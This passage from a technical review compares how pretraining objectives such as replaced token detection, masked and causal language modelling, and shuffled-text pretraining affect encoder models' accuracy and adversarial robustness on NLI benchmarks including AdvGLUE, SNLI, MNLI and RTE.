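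ELECTRA's average is lower than RoBERTa's only because of MNLI and RTE. On the other three tasks, ELECTRA averages 56.0% and RoBERTa 53.5%, but both models fall about 40 points below their clean scores. On film reviews, for instance, both score about 58.5%, which is what a model would get by always answering "positive".

### Reasons to doubt the MNLI and RTE scores

RTE has two labels, so random guessing would score about 50%. ELECTRA scored 23%, so reversing its answers would give 77%, almost as good as DeBERTa. A successful attack can push a model below chance, but these attacks targeted BERT and RoBERTa, which both scored much higher than ELECTRA.

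A mix-up in the order of the labels could also produce such scores, and the MNLI results give a further hint of one. ELECTRA scored 26.9% on the examples from ANLI and 26.3% on number problems from the stress tests, both of which appear only in the MNLI part. Since it averaged 17% on MNLI, it must have scored only about 15% on the remaining attacks, which are mostly automatic. RoBERTa shows the opposite pattern, with 16.6% and 28.4% on those two groups and about 51% on the rest. A model whose labels are in the wrong order scores lowest where its real answers are best, which would explain why ELECTRA did worst on the examples where RoBERTa scored highest.

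This is only a possibility, since ELECTRA might really be vulnerable to these attacks. Checking it would require only ELECTRA's predictions and the correct labels.

The models also differed in fine-tuning. RoBERTa trained for ten epochs on every task, while ELECTRA trained for ten on RTE but only two on MNLI. Bandel and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning can reduce a model's reliance on word overlap, so the shorter training may have lowered ELECTRA's accuracy on MNLI. It can't explain the RTE score, because both models trained for ten epochs on that task.

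Scores vary widely even when the pretrained model is the same. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa with three methods intended to make it more robust. Its RTE score under attack was 45.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 39.5%, 62.2% and 70.4% with the three methods, a wider range than the gap between ELECTRA and RoBERTa. The method that gave 62.2% on RTE lowered the MNLI score from 50.8% to 31.6%.

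### Results by type of word substitution

The prediction about RTD concerns swapped words, so the scores for the five word-level attacks are more relevant than the overall average. The next table gives mean accuracy over the five tasks.

| Attack | Replacement for the original word | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | A misspelling | 32.0 | 57.2 | 45.1 | 67.6 | 74.9 |
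| TextFooler | A word with a similar embedding | 42.0 | 56.5 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| BERT-ATTACK | A word that BERT predicts in context | 45.2 | 60.5 | 48.0 | 73.5 | 68.0 |
| SememePSO | A word with related meaning from a knowledge base | 45.9 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| CompAttack | A mixture of these | 33.9 | 55.9 | 47.3 | 59.5 | 62.5 |

BERT-ATTACK is the attack that most resembles RTD, because a masked language model chooses the replacements, as in ELECTRA's pretraining. ELECTRA does better on it than on the other four attacks, but so do RoBERTa and ALBERT, so it may simply be milder. ELECTRA also still trails RoBERTa on it by 12.5 points. Compared with BERT, ELECTRA does much better on misspellings but less than three points better on each of the three attacks that substitute real words (TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and SememePSO). If practice at spotting plausible substitutes were what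 protected ELECTRA, its advantage over BERT should be larger on these three attacks than on misspellings.

MNLI and RTE contribute to all these averages, so a labelling error in those tasks would have lowered the averages too. But ELECTRA loses nearly as much as RoBERTa even on the tasks with unremarkable scores. AdvGLUE therefore counts against the idea that RTD is enough to make a model resistant to attack. It can't rule out a smaller benefit, because RoBERTa and ELECTRA learned from different text collections, ALBERT-XXLarge had about ten times ELECTRA's pretraining compute, and DeBERTa has a different attention mechanism.

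### One misleading word

ELECTRA was also easy to mislead in a small SNLI experiment from *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024). The experiment used universal triggers, which are words that push a model towards a wrong label when placed in front of almost any hypothesis. A search program found the triggers by attacking an older network without BERT-style pretraining, rather than ELECTRA itself.

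One trigger for entailed examples was "nobody", and about 96% of the SNLI examples containing it are contradictions. The attacked hypotheses look like "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". The table gives ELECTRA-Small's accuracy for each correct label.

| Word added to the hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| Random word | 71.2 | 84.0 | 91.6 |
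| Trigger | 25.8 | 25.8 | 83.6 |
| Trigger, after further fine-tuning | 90.1 | 87.5 | 92.0 |

RTD trains a model to detect words that don't belong, and "Nobody" plainly doesn't belong at the start of that sentence. Yet the fine-tuned model used it as evidence of contradiction. Being able to detect a misplaced word evidently doesn't lead a model to ignore it, especially after fine-tuning on SNLI, where the word predicts a label.

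Fine-tuning on 6,000 more examples, half of them with triggers, restored normal accuracy. Verma and Agarwal conclude that the weakness came from artifacts in SNLI. This seems right, because so little extra data is unlikely to undo a lasting effect of pretraining. Accuracy drops least on contradictions, which Verma and Agarwal suggest is because contradictions contain more giveaway words of their own. The experiment had no masked model for comparison, so it can't show whether RTD made ELECTRA more or less vulnerable. Some readers might also think "nobody" changes the sentence's meaning, in which case the original label is no longer clearly right.

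### RTD against masking on the same data

To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers need models trained on the same text. Clark and colleagues pretrained BERT and ELECTRA models of three sizes for this purpose, and He and colleagues replaced masking with RTD in DeBERTa. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) compared French models trained on one corpus. The table gives clean accuracy or, for GLUE, average clean scores. XNLI is a translated version of MNLI.

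| Comparison | Test | Masking | RTD | Main remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and ELECTRA, small | GLUE | 75.1 | 79.9 | Training steps (equal compute) |
| BERT and ELECTRA, base | GLUE | 82.2 | 85.1 | Training steps (equal compute) |
| BERT and ELECTRA, large | MNLI | 89.6 | 90.5 | Generator used by ELECTRA |
| DeBERTa, base | MNLI | 86.3 | 88.8 | Extra compute for the generator |
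| French RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 | XNLI | 81.8 | 84.8 | Attention mechanism |
| French ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3 | XNLI | 83.3 | 84.8 | Architecture and number of epochs |

RTD comes out ahead every time. On the two inference tests, its lead is between 0.9 and 3.0 points.

The comparisons by Clark and colleagues are the best controlled, because the models share an architecture and a compute budget. ELECTRA's generator uses part of that budget, so the small ELECTRA trained for 1 million steps and the small BERT for 1.5 million. Among the large models, ELECTRA's lead is much bigger on RTE (86.8% against 79.5%) than on MNLI. On RTE, the lead amounts to about 20 more correct answers, and both scores are medians over ten fine-tuning runs. But the BERT baseline may have been weak. RoBERTa scored 82.7% on RTE with slightly less compute, and Clark and colleagues say their models might have benefited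 from more tuning or from RoBERTa's training text.

They also pretrained versions halfway between BERT and ELECTRA to find out where the improvement comes from. Suppose the generator has replaced "paid" with "seen" in the sentence "The doctor was paid by the actor".

| Version | What the model does | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Predicts "paid" from a sentence with a mask token | 82.2 |
| Replace MLM | Predicts "paid" from the sentence with "seen" | 82.4 |
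| ELECTRA 15% | Judges only whether "seen" is original | 82.4 |
| All-Tokens MLM | Predicts the original word at all seven positions | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA | Judges all seven words | 85.0 |

ELECTRA scores 2.8 points higher than BERT. Removing the mask token accounts for 0.2 points of that lead, learning from every position for 1.9, and detecting replaced words instead of predicting the original ones for 0.7. ELECTRA 15% does as well as Replace MLM, even though a yes-or-no answer conveys far less information than a word from the whole vocabulary. The number of positions the model learns from seems to matter more than the amount of information at each.

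RTD therefore helps mostly by getting more out of the same text and compute. This could improve robustness indirectly, since Samuel and colleagues found that longer masked pretraining raises HANS scores. But faster learning doesn't explain the whole benefit, because ELECTRA was still almost five points ahead after the small models had trained until they stopped improving.

Replace MLM and All-Tokens MLM may prepare a model better for word-substitution attacks than RTD does, because they train it to predict what a wrong word should have been, whereas RTD only trains it to flag the word. Attacking all five versions would test this directly, but Clark and colleagues compared them only on GLUE.

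### DeBERTaV3 and the French and Latvian comparisons

He and colleagues trained their RTD models on Wikipedia and books, in the same base size as the masked DeBERTa. The 2.5-point gain in the table comes from a version that shares embeddings between generator and discriminator, as ELECTRA does. Accuracy was 88.3% with separate embeddings and 89.3% with DeBERTaV3's own sharing method. The generator is half as deep as the discriminator, so each training step took noticeably more computation than masking alone.

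These versions also bear on the claim that RTD separates the representations of similar words. The average similarity between the discriminator's embeddings was 0.02 with ordinary sharing and 0.29 with DeBERTaV3's method. DeBERTaV3's version was more accurate even though its embeddings were more similar, so RTD probably doesn't work by spreading words further apart. A synonym attack on both versions would show whether the spread affects robustness, which clean MNLI accuracy doesn't measure.

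In the French comparison, DeBERTaV3 scored higher than the masked ModernBERT on all five tasks, including XNLI, even though it read their shared corpus of 275 billion tokens only once and ModernBERT read it more than three times. Antoun and colleagues credit both DeBERTaV3's attention mechanism and RTD, but their experiment can't separate the two. DeBERTaV3 also had the advantage of more computing time. Its single pass took about 2,700 GPU-hours, while ModernBERT processed a trillion tokens in 1,300, partly because DeBERTa lacked some recent software optimisations.

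Znotins (2026), in *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian*, trained the same three kinds of model on one Latvian corpus, for 100 billion tokens each. The RTD model had the best overall results. Its largest lead was on COPA, where a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The RTD model scored 76.2%, ahead of the base ModernBERT (63.7%) and RoBERTa (61.8%). It also led on recognising ungrammatical sentences made by deleting or swapping words, a task that resembles RTD. None of the tests covered NLI, and the models again differed in architecture, so this is weaker evidence on this question than the English comparisons.

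### What a one-bit signal leaves out

A model trained by RTD predicts only whether each word was replaced. According to Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, its final layer therefore doesn't need to retain which word is at a position or what surrounds it, and can discard everything that doesn't help to detect a replacement. A masked model needs to keep information about the word and its context because it has to predict the missing word.

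The effect is clearest when a model has to represent a whole text as a single vector, for example to find documents that match a search query. In one comparison that Shtopko and colleagues cite, DeBERTaV3-base scored 20.2 and BERT-base scored 38.9 after the same fine-tuning for search. The French models show the same reversal. The RTD model was the better classifier but averaged 31.2 on tests of text vectors, while the masked RoBERTa-type model averaged 51.7. Other researchers found that ELECTRA's last layer produces worse sentence vectors than its earlier layers.

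Antoun and colleagues attributed this weakness to DeBERTa's architecture. Shtopko and colleagues reply that DeBERTa models trained by masking don't have it, which suggests that the pretraining objective causes it.

Their remedy is an additional task called boundary-window reconstruction. For each word, a program picks a random window of 3 to 12 tokens with the word somewhere inside. The model must then recover the word using only the final-layer vectors at the two ends of the window. If the target is "paid" and the window is "doctor was paid by", the model has to work from the vectors for "doctor" and "by". It combines them according to distance:

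combined vector = (1 − α) × h(left) + α × h(right), with α = (i − l) / (w − 1)

Here i is the position of the target, l is the left end of the window and w is its length. In the example, i is 4, l is 2 and w is 4, so α is 2/3 and the nearer word, "by", counts for twice as much as "doctor". After normalising the combined vector, a small extra network predicts the original word from it. The target is always the original, even if the generator has replaced it in the input. The two losses are then added:

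joint loss = RTD loss + 0.003 × reconstruction loss

Every word is both a target and a boundary for its neighbours, so every final-layer vector has to carry information about the words around it. Simply adding masking would cause a conflict, because the vector for a replaced word would have to encode both that the word is wrong and what the right word was.

The English model has 31 million parameters and scored 86.0 on GLUE. Ettin-Enc-32m, a masked model of similar size that follows ModernBERT's recipe, scored 83.5, and the two did about equally well on tests of text embeddings. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new pretraining task. Both kinds of test use unperturbed text.

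The lack of this information could either help or hurt robustness. A final layer that keeps little about the exact word might react less to a synonym. But the layer still has to represent how well each word fits, so a slightly odd synonym could stand out more than it does in a masked model. Training the same network with and without the reconstruction task, then attacking both versions, would show which effect is stronger.

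### Words with opposite meanings

RTD may be more useful when changing a word changes the label. In *Prompting ELECTRA*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) used the released base models as classifiers with little or no fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they added "It was great" or "It was terrible" to it and chose the word that ELECTRA rated as more likely to be original. For inference tasks, they also used one word per label. BERT and RoBERTa instead received a mask token in that position and chose between the same words.

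The table gives clean accuracy. "Few examples" means 16 per label, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Training | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | None | 43.5 | 48.1 | 51.9 |
| MNLI | Few examples | 47.9 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| SNLI | None | 38.7 | 48.8 | 56.6 |
| SNLI | Few examples | 51.0 | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| RTE | None | 48.7 | 53.4 | 57.8 |
| RTE | Few examples | 57.5 | 62.7 | 67.0 |

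ELECTRA leads throughout, although its 1.7-point lead over RoBERTa on MNLI with few examples is within the variation between runs. The lead shrinks with more training data. Xia and colleagues found that RoBERTa had caught up on four datasets by about 256 examples per label.

They suggest that ELECTRA benefits from its generator's mistakes. When they hid the word "terrible" in a sentence, RoBERTa often gave "great" a similar probability, because both words fit the same gaps. A generator trained by masking would probably do the same and sometimes insert "great" where the text had "terrible". The discriminator would then have to learn to use the context to tell the two words apart.

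This is plausible, and a model needs to tell opposites apart to recognise many contradictions. But the evidence is indirect, because Xia and colleagues looked at RoBERTa's predictions rather than those of ELECTRA's own generator. It also concerns changes in meaning, and a model could get better at noticing those without becoming more resistant to synonym attacks.

### Training ELECTRA on negation

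Masked models handle negation badly. BERT-base completes both "____ is the capital of Germany" and "____ is not the capital of Germany" with "Berlin". Bhattarai and Erk (2024), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, tested whether further RTD training could fix this in ELECTRA-Small. They labelled one word as replaced in false sentences such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany", so that the correct output depended on "not".

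They prepared two collections of such text, each mixed with ordinary passages from books and Wikipedia. One contained 1,448 reformatted inference examples, and the other contained 140,000 examples based on LAMA, a set of factual statements. To stop the model from flagging a noun whenever "not" appeared, the second collection also included true statements and affirmative sentences with a random wrong word.

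After this training, Bhattarai and Erk fine-tuned the models as usual on RTE, MNLI or SNLI. They measured clean accuracy on the ordinary development data and robustness to negation on hand-built examples with added negation.

| Model | RTE standard | RTE negated | MNLI standard | MNLI negated | SNLI standard | SNLI negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Small | 61.4 | 50.4 | 81.9 | 61.0 | 89.5 | 46.9 |
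| With inference examples | 58.1 | 54.5 | 81.3 | 60.7 | 89.6 | 47.6 |
| With factual statements | 62.5 | 70.3 | 81.4 | 61.6 | 89.3 | 42.3 |

Factual statements raised accuracy on negated RTE by 19.9 points, from roughly chance level, and barely changed accuracy on standard RTE. They made almost no difference on negated MNLI, and accuracy fell by 4.6 points on negated SNLI. The RTE scores are medians of three runs, but the others come from single runs, so the decline on SNLI may be smaller than it looks. The inference examples had little effect anywhere, perhaps because there were so few.

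Bhattarai and Erk attribute the SNLI result to the fine-tuning data. Only 1.19% of SNLI's training examples contain a negation, compared with about 7% in RTE, and the loss on negated SNLI examples began to rise almost as soon as fine-tuning started. The model seems to have picked up other clues and lost whatever it had learned about negation.

On MNLI they blame the neutral label. When they replaced all neutral examples in the training and test data with entailments and contradictions, accuracy on the negated set rose to between 88% and 89% for all three models. Part of this rise comes from having two labels instead of three. Unmodified ELECTRA did as well as the others (88.9%), so the additional RTD training did not improve accuracy once the neutral examples were gone.

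The gain on RTE may not be specific to RTD either. Bhattarai and Erk didn't train a masked model on the same text, but Arian Hosseini and others had earlier trained BERT further to make false completions of negated sentences less likely. BERT also improved on negated RTE, but gained only 1.5 points on SNLI and hardly changed on MNLI. The same pattern under both objectives suggests that the negated sentences and the fine-tuning data mattered more than whether the model had to predict words or detect replacements.

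## Shuffled words and pretraining on unusual objectives

The experiments described so far used models pretrained on text in its normal word order. When fine-tuned for NLI, such models often give the same answer even after the words of a sentence are shuffled so thoroughly that it no longer makes sense. A masked model pretrained on shuffled text can come within a few points of a normal one on MNLI, and some pretraining tasks with no obvious connection to language work almost as well as masking. These results raise the question of whether clean tests can distinguish between pretraining objectives.

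### Shuffled test sentences

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, fine-tuned six models on ordinary MNLI data and shuffled only the test sentences. They shuffled the premise and the hypothesis separately, moving every word to a new position, and made 100 versions of each pair. They left out pairs in which either sentence had fewer than six tokens, because such short sentences have too few possible orders. This removed about a third of the matched MNLI development set.

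For example, the premise "Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants" entails "There are boats close to bars and restaurants." One shuffled version of the premise is "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily", and the hypothesis becomes "bars restaurants are There and to close boats." RoBERTa-large predicted entailment for both the original pair and the shuffled pair.

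A model should keep the same answer when a test introduces a typo, because a reader can still tell that "athleet" means "athlete" and the original label remains correct. Shuffling, however, removes information that the label depends on, such as who paid whom, and most orders of a sentence's words do not form a statement. Nothing follows from a premise that isn't a statement, so such an example has no correct label.

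Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues say a model could reasonably respond to shuffled input by always answering "neutral" or by considering all three labels equally likely. A model that keeps its original answer is treating the text as a bag of words, a collection without any order.

This argument is weaker for pairs like the one about the boats, where a person forced to guess might also choose entailment. A model's confidence is therefore more worrying than its choice of label. On MNLI and SNLI, the Transformers were usually very confident when they gave a shuffled pair its original label.

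### What the 98.7% figure means

Let rᵢ be the share of the 100 shuffled versions of pair i that receive the original pair's correct label. The paper uses four measures:

- Ωmax: the share of pairs for which at least one version receives the correct label
- Ωrand: the share of pairs for which rᵢ is above one third
- Pᶜ: the average rᵢ for pairs that the model classified correctly in normal order
- Pᶠ: the average rᵢ for pairs that the model got wrong in normal order but right in at least one shuffled version

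If a model gives the correct label to 71 versions of one pair and 2 versions of another, both pairs count towards Ωmax, but only the first counts towards Ωrand. The table gives percentages for matched MNLI development data. The last three models are older networks without BERT-style pretraining.

| Model | Accuracy in normal order | Ωmax | Ωrand | Pᶜ | Pᶠ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6 | 98.7 | 79.4 | 70.7 | 38.3 |
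| BART-large | 90.2 | 98.9 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 39.3 |
| DistilBERT | 80.0 | 96.8 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 34.3 |
| InferSent | 65.8 | 90.4 | 71.2 | 84.2 | 35.9 |
| ConvNet | 63.1 | 92.6 | 68.4 | 77.3 | 34.0 |
| BiLSTM | 66.2 | 92.5 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 35.1 |

For 98.7% of the pairs, RoBERTa gives the correct label to at least one shuffled version. Random guessing would do even better, because its chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰, which is practically 100%.

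The other measures are more informative. Random guessing would give a Pᶜ of 33% and an Ωrand of about 50%, well below RoBERTa's 70.7% and 79.4%. RoBERTa's figures imply an accuracy of 67–68% on a randomly chosen shuffled version, about 23 points lower than in normal order. The model therefore uses word order, but it remains surprisingly accurate without it.

Masked pretraining doesn't seem to be the cause, because the older networks keep their correct answers on 77–84% of shuffled versions, more often than RoBERTa does. The NLI data are a more likely explanation. When Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on shuffled MNLI pairs, it still scored 87.7% on MNLI in normal order. On round 1 of ANLI, a harder test, fine-tuning on shuffled pairs lowered its accuracy from 45.6% to 36.7%. That drop is three times as large as the one on MNLI, so word order apparently matters more on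 ANLI.

The six models include no XLNet, ELECTRA or left-to-right model, so the experiment can't be used to rank pretraining objectives. XLNet isn't pretrained on shuffled sentences either, since its permutation objective leaves the input in normal order.

The human baseline is hard to compare with RoBERTa's score. Two NLI experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs and scored 58.1% and 37.8%. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues conclude that people do much worse than RoBERTa, but they had chosen only shuffled versions that RoBERTa classified correctly, so its score was 100% by design. RoBERTa had misclassified half of the pairs in their normal order. On random shuffled versions of such a mixture, it would average about 54.5%, which is between the two experts' scores. The experts might also have scored lower on random versions, if the ones RoBERTa gets right are easier for people too.

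Fine-tuning can largely remove the problem. The same team added shuffled pairs to RoBERTa's fine-tuning data and trained it to spread its probability evenly over the labels for these pairs. Ωmax on matched MNLI fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on unshuffled pairs rose slightly, from 90.5% to 90.8%. A model that gave every shuffled pair the same label would also have an Ωmax of about a third, so there is little room for further improvement.

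### Masked pretraining on shuffled text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, shuffled the pretraining text instead and kept masking as the objective throughout. They pretrained base-size RoBERTa models on 16 GB of books and Wikipedia, with the words of each sentence in random order, and then fine-tuned them on ordinary text. For comparison, they also shuffled sentences while keeping some runs of four words together, drew random words according to their overall frequency, and removed the model's information about word positions. The table gives mean accuracy. For PAWS, the paraphrase test with high word overlap, they fine-tuned the models on its own training data.

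| Pretraining text | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 86.1 | 92.5 | 73.6 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled, with runs of four words kept | 83.8 | 91.7 | 70.9 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled word by word | 82.6 | 89.1 | 68.5 | 89.7 |
| Random words | 71.9 | 66.9 | 53.7 | 58.6 |
| Normal order, no position information | 63.4 | 77.6 | 54.8 | 57.2 |
| No pretraining | 65.7 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 56.6 |

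Normal pretraining improves MNLI accuracy by 20.4 points over no pretraining. Pretraining on random words provides 6.2 of those points. Knowing which words occur in the same sentence adds 10.7, and normal word order adds the last 3.4. Sinha, Jia and colleagues conclude that masked pretraining works mostly because models learn which words occur together.

The effect of word order, which they consider small, is slightly larger than the 0.9 to 3.0 points that separated masking from replaced-token detection (RTD) on MNLI and XNLI. By that standard, word order matters about as much as the choice of objective.

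Models can also learn word order during fine-tuning. When the team shuffled the PAWS fine-tuning data as well, accuracy on normal PAWS sentences fell to 72.0% for the normally pretrained model and 73.3% for the one pretrained on shuffled text. Pretraining matters more with fewer labelled examples. In tests with up to 10,000 examples, the normally pretrained model consistently learned the most efficiently, with especially clear leads on RTE and PAWS.

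The experiment also shows how a robustness score can mislead. On shuffled MNLI test data, the normally pretrained model scored 68.1%, a drop of 18.0 points from its clean accuracy. The model pretrained on shuffled text scored 76.7%, a drop of only 6.0 points. The smaller drop makes it look three times as robust, but it has only learned to rely less on word order.

### Word order that survives shuffling

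In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found that the shuffled text still contained clues about order. Sinha, Jia and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a rare word stayed together in the right order. A model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

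To measure what the models had learned about word order, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide from two words' vectors which came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for the normally pretrained model, 71.8% for the one pretrained on shuffled text and 50.2% for the one without position information. Comparing normal and shuffled pretraining therefore partly means comparing models with more and less information about word order.

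They also fine-tuned the same models on harder tasks. On WinoGrande, a model has to work out whom or what a pronoun refers to, often from who did what to whom. Guessing between the two choices yields 50%. Accuracy was 62.9% after normal pretraining and 55.7% after shuffled pretraining, so shuffling removed more than half of the margin above chance. On ReCoRD, a reading comprehension test, the score fell from 73.5 to 61.1. Researchers had filtered both datasets to remove examples with easy clues, which probably makes word order more important.

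CommitmentBank is the only inference dataset among these additional tasks. Accuracy on it fell from 87.4% to 82.5%, but the dataset is so small that this is a difference of about three answers.

### Replacing masking with simpler tasks

If models mostly learn which words occur together, many different prediction tasks might teach them that. Yamaguchi, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2021) tried five such tasks in *Frustratingly Simple Pretraining Alternatives to Masked Language Modeling*. They pretrained each BERT model on Wikipedia and books for up to five days on two GPUs. The table gives results for the base-size models.

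| Objective | What the model predicts | MNLI | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The hidden word | 80.1 | 77.6 |
| Shuffle | Whether each token has moved | 73.3 | 71.2 |
| Random | Whether each token is a random replacement | 78.6 | 76.4 |
| Shuffle + Random | Whether each token is original, moved or random | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| Token Type | Whether a hidden token is a very common word, a digit, punctuation or a content word | 75.1 | 72.5 |
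| First Char | The first character of a hidden token | 78.2 | 76.7 |

Shuffle + Random resembles ELECTRA's replaced token detection but needs no generator. It beats masking by 1.6 points on the GLUE average but trails it by 1.5 points on MNLI. Its largest gains are on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset, and CoLA, where a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Training to spot misplaced words probably helps with CoLA in particular.

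Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, included two pretraining tasks that people would find meaningless. In the first, called ASCII, the model adds up the numerical codes of a hidden token's characters and predicts the remainder after division by five. For "paid", the sum is 112 + 97 + 105 + 100 = 414, so the answer is 4. In the second, the model predicts a label from 0 to 4 that is randomly assigned to each hidden token, so it can't work out the label from the text.

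They also tested the models with nine probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a sentence, such as its length or the tense of its main verb, from a pretrained model's vectors. The table gives MNLI accuracy for models with four, eight and twelve layers, and the two averages for the largest model.

| Objective | MNLI, 4 layers | MNLI, 8 layers | MNLI, 12 layers | GLUE average | Probe average |
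|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 75.8 | 78.3 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 76.4 |
| Shuffle + Random | 75.1 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 78.1 |
| First Char | 74.5 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 76.4 |
| ASCII | 72.9 | 75.1 | 76.8 | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Random labels | 70.7 | 72.9 | 67.5 | 56.4 | 67.3 |

The ASCII model scores only 0.3 points below the masked model on average across the probes, and Shuffle + Random ties with masking on GLUE. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that data and model size may matter more than the objective. Their experiment supports this only in part, since they never varied the data. Going from four layers to twelve adds 5.6 points on MNLI under masking, which is similar to the 4.6 points gained by replacing ASCII with masking in the largest model.

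With random labels, which serve as a control, the largest model scores 67.5% on MNLI, close to the 65.7% that Sinha, Jia and colleagues obtained with a RoBERTa that had no pretraining. Much of that score probably comes from fine-tuning. The ASCII model does far better, probably because its labels depend on the hidden word. To predict them, it has to learn which words fit the context, much as a masked model does. A task that looks meaningless to people can therefore still teach a model about language.

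These results suggest that clean tests are a poor way to choose between objectives. A model pretrained to restore words and one pretrained to detect misplaced words can tie on GLUE and on a set of probes, but they may still react differently to typos, synonyms or misleading word overlap.

### Why real differences may stay hidden

Small models may not benefit fully from a better objective. In Alajrami and Aletras's experiment, the gap on MNLI between masking and ASCII grows from 2.9 points with four layers to 4.6 with twelve, and the other three alternatives also fall further behind masking. Models of all three sizes processed 16 million training sequences, so the wider gaps don't come from more training text. The gaps might be wider in even larger models.

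Short training can have a similar effect. The experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues used a sixteenth as many sequences as BERT's original pretraining. With the Shuffle objective, an eight-layer model scored 77.3% on MNLI but a twelve-layer model scored only 73.3%, which suggests that five days of pretraining weren't enough for the larger model.

In a more extreme case, Brüel-Gabrielsson and Scarvelis (2022, *Relative Position Prediction as Pre-training for Text Encoders*) moved 60% of the words and trained a model to predict how far apart words belong. It scored 62.6% on MNLI, compared with 59.7% for a model pretrained with masking. But they pretrained each model for only about four hours on one GPU, and both scores are below that of the RoBERTa without pretraining, although the fine-tuning recipes differ. A comparison this early in training is weak evidence of which objective is better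 after full training.

Weak probes are another possible reason. A probe has its own training data, so it can learn part of the task itself. Among the eight-layer models, the one with random labels beat the masked model on four of the nine probes, including verb tense and the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure. Alajrami and Aletras also misreport one result in their text, crediting masking with 83.6% on a probe for the main parts of a sentence. In their results table, Shuffle + Random scored 83.6% and masking scored 76.9%.

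Sinha, Jia and colleagues found much larger differences when they tested the models without training a classifier. They hid a verb and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatically correct form than to the wrong one. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, the normally pretrained model chose correctly 91.2% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the model pretrained on shuffled text. The same two models differed by only 3.4 points on MNLI.

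*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, concludes that many sentences can be understood without word order but a minority can't. Tests built around that minority, such as HANS, should therefore distinguish between pretraining objectives better than GLUE does. But Yamaguchi and colleagues tested their models only on GLUE and a question-answering dataset, and Alajrami and Aletras tested theirs only on GLUE and the probes. Running HANS on the masked, Shuffle + Random and ASCII models would show whether objectives with similar clean scores also lead to similar robustness.

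## Left-to-right models, from GPT-2 to current large language models

The experiments so far have rarely included causal language modelling (CLM), the objective of the GPT models, although it is now the usual starting point for large language models. A 2023 comparison concluded that GPT-2 was more robust than BERT and T5, but on the larger inference datasets the three models lose almost the same share of their accuracy. Much larger left-to-right models can do better, but they differ from BERT in so many ways that it is hard to tell whether the objective is responsible.

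### GPT-2, BERT and T5 under eight perturbations

In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) compared base-size models on the GLUE tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 but downloaded versions of BERT that others had fine-tuned. T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer as text. It was trained on restoring missing stretches of text and on labelled tasks.

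The eight perturbations were:

- removing nouns
- removing verbs
- removing the first word
- removing the last word
- swapping words
- replacing characters, each with a probability of 10%
- adding irrelevant words, one for every ten in the text
- changing the gender of words, such as "him" to "her"

Their robustness score is one minus the relative drop, so a model with no drop scores 1. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent and average robustness over the eight perturbations, calculated from the published scores.

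| Task | BERT clean | GPT-2 clean | T5 clean | BERT robustness | GPT-2 robustness | T5 robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.1 | 81.8 | 85.8 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| QNLI | 90.8 | 87.1 | 91.7 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| RTE | 64.1 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

On MNLI and QNLI, the models differ by at most 0.01. Changed characters reduce accuracy the most on MNLI, where BERT keeps 67% of its accuracy, GPT-2 66% and T5 68%. GPT-2 then has the lowest accuracy of the three, at about 54%.

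GPT-2 stands out only on RTE, where its clean accuracy of 56.7% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing and so has little room to fall. With changed characters, all three models score between 53% and 56%, so BERT and T5 fall to about GPT-2's clean accuracy. On WNLI, a small GLUE task about what a pronoun refers to, BERT's robustness is exactly 1.00 under every perturbation, even with the nouns removed. A model that gives almost every example the same label would produce this result.

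GPT-2's biggest lead comes from the paraphrase dataset MRPC. Character changes cut BERT's accuracy there from 83% to about 36%, but GPT-2's only from 72% to about 70%. However, about two thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so a model would score about 67% by always answering "paraphrase" and about 33% by always answering "not a paraphrase". The typos may simply have pushed BERT towards answering "not a paraphrase" and GPT-2 towards answering "paraphrase".

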